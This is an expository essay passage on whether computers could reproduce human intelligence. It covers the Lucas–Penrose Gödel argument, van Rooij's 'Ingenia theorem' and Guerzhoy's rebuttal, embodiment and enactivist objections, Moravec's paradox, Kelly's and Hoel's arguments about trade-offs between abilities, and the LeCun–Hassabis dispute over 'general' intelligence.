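In 1994 Penrose concluded, more carefully, that mathematicians do not discover truths by following an algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning one that yields only truths. He considered it very implausible that they follow an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they could never recognise as sound. He inferred that the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate, and he looked for them in a future theory of quantum gravity. He therefore accepts that the brain is a physical system but denies that a computer could do whatever a brain does.

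### Does the mathematician know that G is true?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true. The mathematician can prove this, but so can F, so it gives her no advantage over the machine. To conclude that G is true, she also has to know that F is consistent.

A mathematician often does know that a simple system is consistent. Nearly all mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, so they accept the corresponding G as true. But nobody thinks those axioms capture everything a mathematician can do. The F in the argument has to include all her methods of proof, and as a program it might be billions of lines long. She could hardly check its consistency by reading it.

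She might reason instead that F is consistent because she is. Experience suggests that people are poor judges of whether their own beliefs are consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few logical principles that seemed evident to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction. If Frege, who was among the best logicians who ever lived, could be wrong about a handful of axioms, a mathematician can't just assume that everything she would ever accept is consistent.

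In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), Paul Benacerraf drew a weaker conclusion from the argument. A person might be a machine but be unable to work out which one. She could then never write down her own F, recognise it as hers and know that it was consistent, so she could never use its G to show that she was more than a machine. This is a surprising limit on self-knowledge, but she could still be a machine.

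C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with a sentence much simpler than Gödel's: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, but everyone else can see that it is true and say so. Few people would conclude that everyone else has a power of thought that Lucas lacks, because the same kind of sentence can be written about anyone. Whiteley's sentence is not arithmetic, so the parallel with Gödel is loose, but it shows that a thinker who cannot assert a particular truth is not necessarily inferior to one who can.

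### Turing's reply and human error

In 1950, Turing had answered an earlier form of the argument, which he called the mathematical objection. He accepted that any particular machine will answer some questions wrongly or not at all, but replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free from such limits. He added that people give wrong answers too often to have much reason to be pleased when a machine gives one. He called outwitting a machine in this way a "petty triumph", because the person has beaten only that machine, and another might be cleverer than the person.

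In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing argued that Gödel's theorem limits only machines that never make mistakes. The theorem does not prevent a machine that sometimes guesses wrongly from asserting the Gödel sentence G. Mathematicians work in a similar way, trying out conjectures and withdrawing those that fail. Turing thought it unfair to demand that the machine be infallible when the mathematician isn't.

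Lucas and Penrose both answered the point about error. Lucas said that human inconsistencies are lapses, like the occasional malfunction of a machine, and that people give up a contradiction once they notice it. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, yet people do not believe everything. Penrose said that mathematicians can correct their slips. He was interested in what they could establish beyond doubt after enough reflection and criticism, and considered it absurd that this ideal might be inconsistent.

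This answer makes the argument depend on an idealised mathematician. A real one makes a finite number of statements in her life, and for any finite list of statements there is a program that prints it, so a computer could produce every statement she actually makes. The argument needs to concern everything she could prove with unlimited time and all her mistakes corrected. If we idealise the person, we should allow the machine the same corrections. It is also no longer obvious that we know what she would accept, let alone that all of it would be consistent.

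Penrose's 1994 book gives a second argument that tries to avoid inspecting F. Suppose I discover that I am F. I trust my own methods, so I trust F, and I also trust the slightly larger system that adds the premise "I am F". I can then see that this larger system's Gödel sentence is true, but the system cannot prove it. Since the system was supposed to contain everything I can conclude from that premise, I am not F.

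David Chalmers, whose neuron-replacement story supports the opposite side, thought this argument much better than the familiar one. But in a 1995 review he rejected its premise that I know my own methods are sound. He argued that any reasoner, computer or not, who claims to know this with certainty can derive a contradiction from that claim. If so, the contradiction comes from the claim to certainty, and I may still be F. Penrose did not accept this explanation.

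Most logicians and philosophers who have written on the Lucas–Penrose argument think it fails, usually because it relies on the premise that people know they are consistent. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. He hoped the first was true but did not claim that his theorem proved it.

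If the argument were sound, it would badly damage the usual case for machine intelligence. No computer, however powerful, could have all of a mathematician's insight, and the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, that a computer can simulate any finite physical system, would be false of brains. But the argument would not rule out every machine, since engineers might one day build a device that used Penrose's uncomputable physics. It also would not show that computers must fall short at medicine, translation or ordinary mathematics, where nobody needs to recognise the truth of a Gödel sentence for their own methods.

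### Dr Ingenia's task

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), by contrast, accept computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation, but deny that engineers could reproduce human cognition in practice. They quote Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. They dispute the claim, common in the AI industry, that machine learning will inevitably produce human-level AI soon.

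Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with advantages no real engineer has. She has free access to any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She can collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes, and she has a guarantee that a program for human behaviour exists. The researchers reason that if the task is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard for everyone else.

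The formal version of her task uses these symbols:

- **s** is a situation, described by a string of n binary digits, so there are 2ⁿ possible situations.
- **B** is the set of all possible behaviours, each described by a string of m binary digits, and |B| is the number of them.
- **Bₛ** is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s, and |Bₛ| is the number of those. For simplicity, this number is the same in every situation.
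- **D** is the distribution from which the examples come. It determines how often each pairing of a situation with a behaviour turns up.
- **A** is the algorithm Dr Ingenia is looking for, and A(s) is its behaviour in situation s.
- **K** is the greatest length that the program for A may have. One can think of it as the memory of her computer.
- **ε(n)** is the margin by which A has to beat chance.
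- **δ(n)** is the probability with which her training method has to find a good enough A.

Dr Ingenia receives K and a way of sampling from D. She has to find a program of length at most K such that, with probability at least δ(n), its algorithm satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn at random from D. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. Both ε(n) and δ(n) may be small, but they must be "non-negligible", meaning that for large n they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed power d.

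Suppose each behaviour is encoded as three binary digits, giving eight possible behaviours. When a neighbour says good morning, two of the eight would be human-like, perhaps smiling and saying good morning back. A program that picks at random succeeds with probability 2/8, or 25 per cent. If situations are encoded as ten digits and ε(n) is 1/n², Dr Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 26 per cent of the time. If δ(n) is 1/n, nine out of ten of her training runs may produce nothing useful. At a hundred digits, the required success rate falls to 25.01 per cent.

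The "Ingenia theorem" is that even this task is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that may look human in casual tests but will fail rigorous ones. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because these must also handle an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because engineers who could quickly make and join the pieces could also quickly make the whole.

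### How the proof works

The proof connects Dr Ingenia's task to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Imagine an unlimited supply of strings of n binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1. Someone promises that one of two things is true:

- An efficient program of length at most k predicts every label correctly.
- No program of length at most k is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, unrelated to δ(n).

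The problem is to decide whether perfect prediction is possible or nothing can beat a coin toss by more than a tiny allowance. The allowance above one half shrinks very quickly as the strings get longer. If δ is 1/2, it is about one in a thousand for strings of a hundred digits and about one in a million for strings of four hundred. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that the problem is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart.

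Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method on samples and keep the program it produces.
3. Test that program on fresh samples.
4. Repeat this many times and pick the program with the best score.
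5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that perfect prediction is possible. Otherwise, answer that it is not.

If no short program beats a coin toss, the learning method cannot produce one. If a perfect program exists, each run has at least a probability δ(n) of finding a program that beats a coin toss, and repetition makes success very likely. If δ(n) is one in ten, for example, the chance that fifty runs all fail is about one in two hundred. The whole procedure takes polynomial time, so it would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution. Therefore, Dr Ingenia has no fast learning method.

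### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks the proof establishes something different from what van Rooij and colleagues claim. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he objects that the meaning of D changes. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr Ingenia, D describes how humans behave, but in the proof D can be any distribution from which a computer can draw samples in polynomial time. A learning method that works on human behaviour might fail completely on the labelled strings of Perfect-vs-Chance. Nobody could then use it to solve that problem, so there would be no contradiction.

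One could repair the proof by requiring Dr Ingenia's method to work for every such distribution, but then it would have to learn any pattern, not just human behaviour. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some patterns are easy to compute but impossible to learn efficiently, so this version of the theorem adds little to what we know about people.

Guerzhoy supports the objection by showing that the proof's reasoning leads to a false conclusion. The proof uses nothing specific to human behaviour, so one could replace that behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to test image recognition. The same reasoning would then prove that no machine can learn to label the photographs, but a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. Someone might say the network was incredibly lucky, but nobody could say that about Guerzhoy's other example, telling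 dark images from bright ones by their average brightness.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of that type are hard in general. Sudoku on ever larger grids is believed to be intractable, but anyone can finish a grid with one empty square. The proof shows that hard cases exist, but not whether human behaviour is one of them.

The low pass mark makes this worse for van Rooij and colleagues. In the example of the neighbour, every situation allows two behaviours out of eight, so each behaviour is acceptable in 25 per cent of situations on average. If smiling is acceptable more often, say in 40 per cent of situations, a program that always smiles passes easily without having learned anything else. People do have such habits, but the distributions that make the theorem true must lack even these simple regularities, so they look very little like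 human behaviour. This also casts doubt on the claim that existing AI systems fail to reach the theorem's low standard. A higher standard would be reasonable, but it would require a new argument that human behaviour is hard to learn.

### Could someone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy thinks that a repair would need at least a precise definition of "human-like", though he does not claim that a repair is impossible. A mathematical proof about human behaviour has to define it, and van Rooij and colleagues describe it only informally. They restrict D to distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, and van Rooij has stressed this restriction on social media. But Guerzhoy points out that it still allows distributions full of gibberish that no person would ever produce.

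A defender could argue that human behaviour includes some of the hard cases, because people can follow any algorithm, even a cipher that nobody could learn from its outputs. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and would need pen and paper for a complicated algorithm. Learning becomes easier if the examples include what they write down. If the examples leave it out, the task may be impossible for an uninteresting reason, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key, and failing at it would hardly make a machine less human.

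A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive biases, the preferences every learner has for some patterns over others before it sees any data. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no set of preferences is best for all possible problems, but a particular problem may have one that suits it very well. The network that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to photographs. Nobody knows whether there are equally suitable preferences for learning to act like a person. A workshop report in Neerlandistiek (2024) gives a more cautious version of the theorem, in which learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Such assumptions are one way to build in preferences, so this version doesn't rule out a learner that has the right ones.

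A version of Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. Van Rooij's group does not seem to have published a direct reply, but van Rooij and Guest maintained their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and again described AI systems as decoys. The theorem alone gives no reason to think that human behaviour is among the hard cases. Guerzhoy acknowledges that he hasn't shown it to be easy either, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable.

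### What the Ingenia theorem would show if it applied to people

A sound version of the proof would still leave human intelligence reproducible in principle, because a program for it would exist. It would show that no method can reliably find such a program in polynomial time from examples of behaviour. Dr Ingenia receives only those examples and a limit on the program's length, so the result would not apply to an engineer who copied the wiring of a brain. It would establish how computing time grows as situations become more complex, but not how much time is needed for situations as complex as the ones people face. It would also still depend on the belief that no fast program, even one that makes random choices, can solve NP-hard problems.

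Guerzhoy argues that people who believe the mind is physical should be wary of relying on P ≠ NP here. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened, and he would sooner doubt P ≠ NP. But his own distinction between a general problem and a single case weakens this argument. Evolution had to produce only one talking species, a single case of limited size, and it did so without using samples of human behaviour. So its success is compatible with P ≠ NP, and with the general learning problem being as hard as van Rooij and colleagues say.

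## The case that intelligence depends on a living body and a shared life

Every intelligent creature that evolution has produced has a body and must keep it alive. Some philosophers and scientists think this is no coincidence, because intelligence develops from moving, eating, avoiding harm and living with others. In their view, a program that does none of these things lacks something essential, however good its answers are. Many of them would not say this makes humans special, because they think octopuses, or even bacteria, also have what computers lack.

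### Acquiring intelligence and having it

A body might be needed to become intelligent but not to remain so, just as a sailor may need years at sea to learn to read the weather but can then do it from an armchair. A stronger claim is that nothing can be intelligent at any moment without a body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) makes a related distinction when it says the body may play a "causal or physically constitutive role" in thinking. If the body is literally part of the thinking, as fingers might be part of a child's counting, then losing it means losing some of the thought.

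In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, the linguist Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Rodger (2026) point out that infants begin learning through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention, and argue that this experience later supports abstract reasoning. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) goes further and hypothesizes that engineers need embodiment to create generally intelligent agents, mainly because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. But a feature shared by every known example may still be unnecessary, just as wings turned out to be unnecessary for flight when people invented balloons.

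*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) says there is good evidence that human concepts depend on sensing and moving, but that the claim that a system without a body can't be generally intelligent "goes beyond the available evidence". Language models have no bodies, but they learned from text written by people who do. If such a model is intelligent, then a learner doesn't need a body of its own, but that wouldn't show that intelligence could arise in a world where nobody had ever had one. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) says it would be unsurprising for any intelligence built from language alone to differ from ours, but that there is no reason to tie intelligence in general to one kind of body.

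### Dreyfus on skill and rules

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onward, argued that intelligence rests on what he called practical coping. Rouse, in *Coping with Intentionality*, describes this as the smooth, mostly unnoticed way people respond to their circumstances. It includes using a fork, walking over rough ground and playing grandmaster chess. Someone absorbed in a conversation adjusts to her chair and the lighting without thinking about either. According to *Battle of Myths* (2019), Dreyfus saw bodily coping as the ground floor of human experience and believed nobody could properly describe the conceptual floors above without understanding it.

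Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Still Can't Do* that any attempt to model intelligence as a set of rules leads to a regress, according to the course notes *Dreyfus*. Suppose a programmer wants a polite robot and writes a rule that it should knock before entering a room. It shouldn't knock at a shop, or when the room is on fire, so she adds these exceptions. The robot then needs rules for recognising a shop and for telling a fire from a barbecue, and those rules will have exceptions too. If it needs a further rule to apply each rule, it can never finish deciding whether to knock. People can decide because at some point they just know what to do, and Dreyfus thought this know-how came from practice with a body.

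Dreyfus's regress argument works well against the programs he first criticised, whose makers tried to write down what people know. It works less well against neural networks, which learn from examples instead of written rules about the world. The rules a network follows are for doing arithmetic on its internal numbers. Turing drew a similar distinction in 1950 between "rules of conduct", such as stopping at red lights, and "laws of behaviour", such as the fact that a person squeaks if you pinch him. People may lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour. Dreyfus's regress concerns rules of conduct, so it doesn't show that a trained network can't acquire know-how. He would need another argument to show that know-how requires a body.

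Dreyfus also denied that coping involves mental representations, which would be another reason to doubt that a computer could do it. In *Ground-level intelligence*, Cappuccio and Wheeler take background know-how as seriously as he does, but argue that rejecting representations is part of what stops him from explaining it.

### Enactivism and having something at stake

Enactivists hold that a living being makes sense of its world by acting in it to stay alive. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that, on this view, perceiving means mastering how sensations change as the body moves. A person learns that a sponge is soft by squeezing it, and the difference between soft and hard might not exist for a creature that couldn't squeeze anything. A living being also constantly maintains its own body, and enactivists think nothing is truly autonomous without this self-maintenance.

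Jaeger, Riedl, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and colleagues (2024) argue on similar grounds in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that cognition is not computation. An organism, they say, has to work out which of the countless features of its surroundings matter, a process they call relevance realization. In chess, a "small world", someone has defined the pieces, moves and goal in advance, but organisms live in a "large world", where nobody has done this. Relevant things share no property that a program could use to identify them. A program could still search for them, but it would first have to determine where to search, which is another problem of relevance, and so on without end.

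Jaeger and colleagues think that organisms avoid this regress because they have goals of their own, and that real motivation comes from being fragile and mortal. A bacterium constantly rebuilds its parts and its outer boundary, and it dies if it stops. Sugar is therefore good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else wants. If it meets both at once, it has to balance one against the other. On this view, a machine has only the goals someone gave it, so nothing is good or bad for the machine itself.

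The regress may not stop machines. Natural selection gave bacteria receptors for some chemicals and not others, so a bacterium doesn't have to search for where to search. Training similarly makes a neural network respond to some features of its input and ignore others. Jaeger and colleagues answer that programmers supplied the network's frame, including the form of its inputs and the target of its training. That is true, but the bacterium didn't supply its own frame either, since its receptors came from natural selection.

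The remaining difference is between pursuing one's own survival and pursuing a goal that someone else set. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that survival is just a difficult, long-term goal in a complicated environment. A hard enough goal in a rich enough digital environment might demand as much intelligence. An enactivist could reply that the digital agent still wouldn't care whether it succeeded. However, chess programs beat human players without caring whether they win.

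Jaeger and colleagues accept that a program can mimic relevance realization, but argue that it can never capture the whole process. They support this partly by comparing the world with mathematics, which Gödel showed nobody can completely formalise. This is only an analogy, because his theorem is about formal systems of arithmetic, not the world. They think the part a program misses affects behaviour, since they say algorithms can't truly improvise, and people can test this by putting machines in unfamiliar situations. If that part made no difference to behaviour, their argument would concern what cognition is and leave open what machines can do.

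### Vallor's mirror

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks language models reflect human intelligence without being intelligent themselves. In her inaugural lecture at the University of Edinburgh, *In a Mirror, Dimly*, she compares the training algorithm to polished glass, human writing to the light that falls on it, and the model's answers to the image. The mirror is unusual because the light also polishes the glass. She says a model seems intelligent because its data came from intelligent people, but "a reflection of a mind is not a mind", just as the reflection of a flame doesn't burn.

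Functionalists think that thinking is more like calculating, where a copy still gives the right sum, than like burning, where a copied flame gives no heat. Vallor's mirror metaphor doesn't show that they are wrong. She also makes a testable claim, that these mirrors "point backward in time". When she asked models for styles of art that nobody had invented, they suggested bio-sculpture and multisensory art, which already existed. Few people would do better. Aaronson's reader Nick Drozd remarked that not many artists find a genuinely new voice. There are also counterexamples in mathematics. Ma and Narayanan mention programs that have discovered new algorithms. One of these programs, from 2024, combined a language model with an automatic checker that threw out its failures. The checker contributed to the results, but the successful ones were not in the training data.

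Vallor also compares AI to a robot that a catapult flings to the top of a mountain. The robot hasn't climbed, so nobody should hire it as a guide. She likens thinking to climbing, a skill that people build through practice and can use on a mountain they have never seen. The comparison is a good warning against judging a system by one impressive answer. However, a catapult aimed at one peak won't reach the next, so the comparison would fit a machine less well the more unfamiliar problems it solved.

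### Intelligence as a shared achievement

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also argue that human intelligence belongs to groups more than to individuals. Scientists, for example, rely on shared methods, institutions and a language that people refined over thousands of years. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger therefore call it a "category error" to compare an AI system with a person as if they were competing on the same terms. They say that AI systems do not cooperate or negotiate meaning, and that these systems learn from a narrow part of humanity, since about 80 per cent of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

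Lone scientists do get too much credit. But if intelligence belongs to the group, an individual person lacks it too, so a machine should be judged by what it could contribute as a member. Noema's *AI Is Evolving* agrees that intelligence is fundamentally social, but holds that it doesn't need biology and that AI agents can gain from cooperation as people do. The social argument is a reason to expect a model on its own to fall short of a civilisation, but it doesn't show that only living things can take part in one.

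### Moravec's paradox and the robots of 2026

In the late 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others noticed that computers did well on intelligence tests but failed at things a toddler can do, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, says that chess and mathematics are easy for machines, while picking up a chess piece or making a peanut butter sandwich is hard. Moravec argued that sight and movement feel effortless to us because they evolved in animals over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning feels difficult because it is recent. Training data probably matters too, because the internet contains a vast amount of writing but no comparable record of how hard fingers press.

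The paradox still largely held in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reported that leading models matched or beat people on PhD-level science questions, while robots succeeded in only 12 per cent of household tasks, such as folding clothes or washing dishes. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) described robots that could do backflips but struggled with stairs or a glass of water. Factories use many robots, but Epoch AI notes that the large majority follow scripted routines or are operated remotely by a person.

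The full report, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), contrasts the 12 per cent figure with 89.4 per cent on RLBench, a simulated test of handling objects. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the lower figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 household activities on which the best team fully completed 12.4 per cent of tasks. BEHAVIOR-1K is also simulated, so neither figure measures how robots perform in real homes. Part of the gap may reflect the length of the chores. If a robot gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete twenty steps in a row only about 12 per cent of the time.

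Moravec's paradox supports Dreyfus's view that everyday coping is a remarkable achievement. It also counts against the idea that abstract thought depends on everyday coping, because machines now answer hard science questions but can't reliably do the washing-up. A follower of Dreyfus could answer that the models still depend on the everyday coping of the people whose writing they were trained on. This is a plausible account of how the models acquired their abilities, but it would not mean that they need a body to use them.

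### The alien, the vat and Stephen Hawking

Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. In a passage quoted at Daily Nous, they argue that people would credit a brain kept alive in a vat with intelligence, as they would the alien that talks by radio. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that his physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They conclude that general intelligence doesn't require the ability to move.

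Will Conner, the reader who also objected to their Oracle of Delphi example, thinks the charge of bias is unfair. As far as he knows, no serious expert says that intelligence requires a human body, and many are happy to call some molluscs intelligent. As he understands it, general intelligence may require receiving feedback from an environment and responding adaptively. Like Daniel Story, he points out that the alien and the brain might be intelligent without having general intelligence. He adds that Hawking had a body and acted on his own initiative throughout.

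Hawking's case is good evidence that a person can keep a powerful intellect after losing most movement. It is much weaker evidence about how a person acquires one, since he grew up able to walk and fell ill as a young man. Children with some muscle diseases are better evidence on that question, because they never crawl or walk but still learn to talk and reason. They suggest that a child can develop intelligence without much movement, although these children still see, touch, get hungry and live among people who talk to them. The brain in a vat supports Chen and colleagues less than it seems to, because in the usual version of the story a computer feeds the brain signals that respond to its attempts to move. The brain therefore still gets plenty of feedback, even without a body.

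### Do agents that use tools get the right feedback?

A language model that only answers questions gets little feedback, but an AI agent gets more. It can run a program, read the error message, change the code and try again. Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires this kind of interaction. They call it grounding, in which symbols get their meaning from consistent connections to something outside them. In their thought experiment, someone asks an agent to make a certain amount of money online by a deadline. The agent sells code fixes and small programs, keeps track of what earns most, and does more of that. A human helper transfers money and gets past website checks for it, but the agent comes up with all the ideas.

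Ma and Narayanan assume that their agent works optimally, so their story can't show that real agents would succeed, but tests give some idea. Stanford HAI reports that agents' accuracy on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose from about 12 per cent to 66.3 per cent, within six points of human performance. These agents respond adaptively to an environment while they work, so they meet at least a modest version of Conner's requirement. A stricter version would require lasting learning. Many agents can save notes for later, but the underlying model usually stays the same after a task, whereas a person who burns her hand is changed by the experience.

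Agents do less well on Conner's other suggested requirement, forming new goals. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in February 2026 that even agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. No tool would let an agent meet Jaeger and colleagues' requirement, because an agent doesn't have to obtain its own electricity to stay in existence. Whether agents pass depends on whether the requirement is feedback, independent goals or having to keep oneself alive. Feedback has the clearest connection with solving problems. Ma and Narayanan themselves expect AI will probably become intelligent with a body first, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build, but they regard that difficulty as a practical obstacle.

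### Aaronson on mortality and copying

Scott Aaronson also considers human fragility important, but he thinks it is what makes people special, because they are mortal and cannot be rerun. He noticed that he never wanted to frame the pictures he made with AI, however good they were, because he knew he could always generate more. Aaronson admits that this is in a sense "completely unfair to AIs", since the picture itself may be just as good. He also asks what it would mean to murder an AI when thousands of copies of it exist on various servers.

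Aaronson considers whether technology might one day make people copyable too. Quantum mechanics forbids a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If a person's identity depends only on which neurons connect and fire, this doesn't matter, because a machine could record and duplicate that information. If identity depends on molecular details, an exact copy may be physically impossible. He leaves open which level matters for identity, but he thinks we almost know that neurons are the right level for cognition. He told a reader that even a crude brain scan could produce something intelligent, but he wanted to know whether it would be the same person.

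Aaronson's proposal is about what we should value, since whether a mind can be copied doesn't affect its ability. A mathematician who could be backed up would prove theorems just as well as before, though her death might no longer be final. Destroying all but one copy of a chatbot would make the remaining copy rarer but no more intelligent. Aaronson suggests teaching AIs to protect beings who "only get one chance", as a safeguard for a future in which machines may be far more capable than we are.

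## The case that reproduction is possible but the trade-offs are ignored

A person can believe that the brain is a physical system, that a computer could do everything the brain does and that intelligence needs no living body, and still object to calling intelligence "only computation". A lorry and a bicycle are both "only transport", but that description omits their differences in fuel, load and parking. Some critics of the AI industry similarly argue that every design for a mind gives up some abilities to gain others, and that people who talk of matching human intelligence leave out what the machines would give up.

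### Kelly's case against a single scale

A popular version of this argument comes from Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argues against people who expect a superhuman AI to take over the world soon. He thinks they wrongly picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that can keep rising forever. Zoologists have no measurement that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly expects AI to add new kinds of thinking, much as engineers who started from flapping wings ended up with propellers and fixed wings, a way of flying that no animal uses.

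Kelly's conclusion that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase doesn't follow. A runner who is faster than another at every distance from 100 metres to the marathon is the better runner, and nobody needs a formula for weighing sprints against marathons to see that. A machine that beat people on every dimension of intelligence would be smarter in the same sense. Kelly predicts that no single machine will do this, and points out that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. His forecast is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the phrase is meaningless.

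Kelly also applies to minds the engineering rule that no design can be the best on every dimension. A general-purpose mind would do many things passably but none as well as a specialist. He thinks the human mind is itself a specialist that evolved to keep one species alive on one planet.

The rule is sound when resources are fixed. With a given battery, a phone maker has to choose between a brighter screen and longer battery life. But a modern phone is faster and lighter than a desktop computer from 1990, has more memory and uses less power, because the older design was nowhere near the best that physics allows. Designers have to give up one strength for another only when a design is already as good as its resources allow. Nobody knows how far brains or computers are from that point, so we can't use the rule to determine whether a machine could beat people at many things at once.

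Kelly's argument about materials starts from the Church–Turing thesis. One computer can imitate another if it has unlimited memory and time, he says, but no real computer has either, and in real life a late answer may be useless. He infers that very human-like thinking will run only on very human-like wet tissue. The closer engineers come to making such tissue, the more sensible it would be to have a baby instead, which takes nine months. (He leaves out the twenty years of upbringing.)

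Kelly is right that the thesis doesn't cover speed. But a difference in speed alone is not a difference in thinking, and silicon might be the faster material. He gives no figures for either one, so he shows only that copying human thought could be impractical.

### Hoel's sliders and Kaura's reply

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel expanded Kelly's argument on his blog. He compared mental abilities to sliders that are mostly linked in opposite directions, so raising attention might lower memory. He cited savants, people with one extraordinary skill and severe difficulties elsewhere. A blogger called Kaura answered both men in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*.

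Kaura concedes that no mind can solve every problem, and that brains may always be the most efficient place to do specifically human thinking, but argues that a machine doesn't have to think like a human, or be perfect at everything, to become far better than people at predicting and influencing the world. Kaura also disputes the idea that mental abilities compete with one another, because they tend to rise and fall together. Someone who does well on vocabulary tests will probably do well on arithmetic tests too. If the abilities competed, we would expect the opposite.

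The correlation between people's abilities is weaker evidence against trade-offs than it looks. Abilities could compete for resources within each brain and still rise together across people, if some brains have more resources than others. Similarly, families with bigger houses also tend to have bigger cars because some families have more money, even though every family has to choose how to divide it. The correlation is still good news for an engineer, because either the abilities don't compete much or more resources can improve them all.

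Kaura adds that a machine could make some trade-offs temporary. If a good memory gets in the way of creativity, a person has to live with that, but a program might turn one module down while it uses another. Some language models already do something similar by sending each question to a specialised part of the network and leaving the rest idle.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He called the generality of human intelligence "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play.

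Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the situations it learns from. But he argued that a general system has an architecture that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

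LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about vocabulary. He granted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. But he said such a person would be horribly inefficient at the vast majority of problems.

On this point LeCun has the better argument. A home computer from the 1980s, with enough disks and enough centuries, could also run any learning program that exists today, so theoretical universality can't be what makes a brain impressive. Hassabis's remark about chess and aeroplanes is better evidence for his side, because it concerns what people have done in the time they had. Natural selection never rewarded anyone for designing a jet engine. (No single brain designed one either, since engineers inherit centuries of other people's work.)

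In an interview published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He calls human intelligence specialised, partly because a $30 gadget can beat its owner at chess. People once made careers out of filling in tables of logarithms, and computers now do that work far better.

### How many problems could a brain solve?

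Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. They say a person with finite memory, time and attention can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

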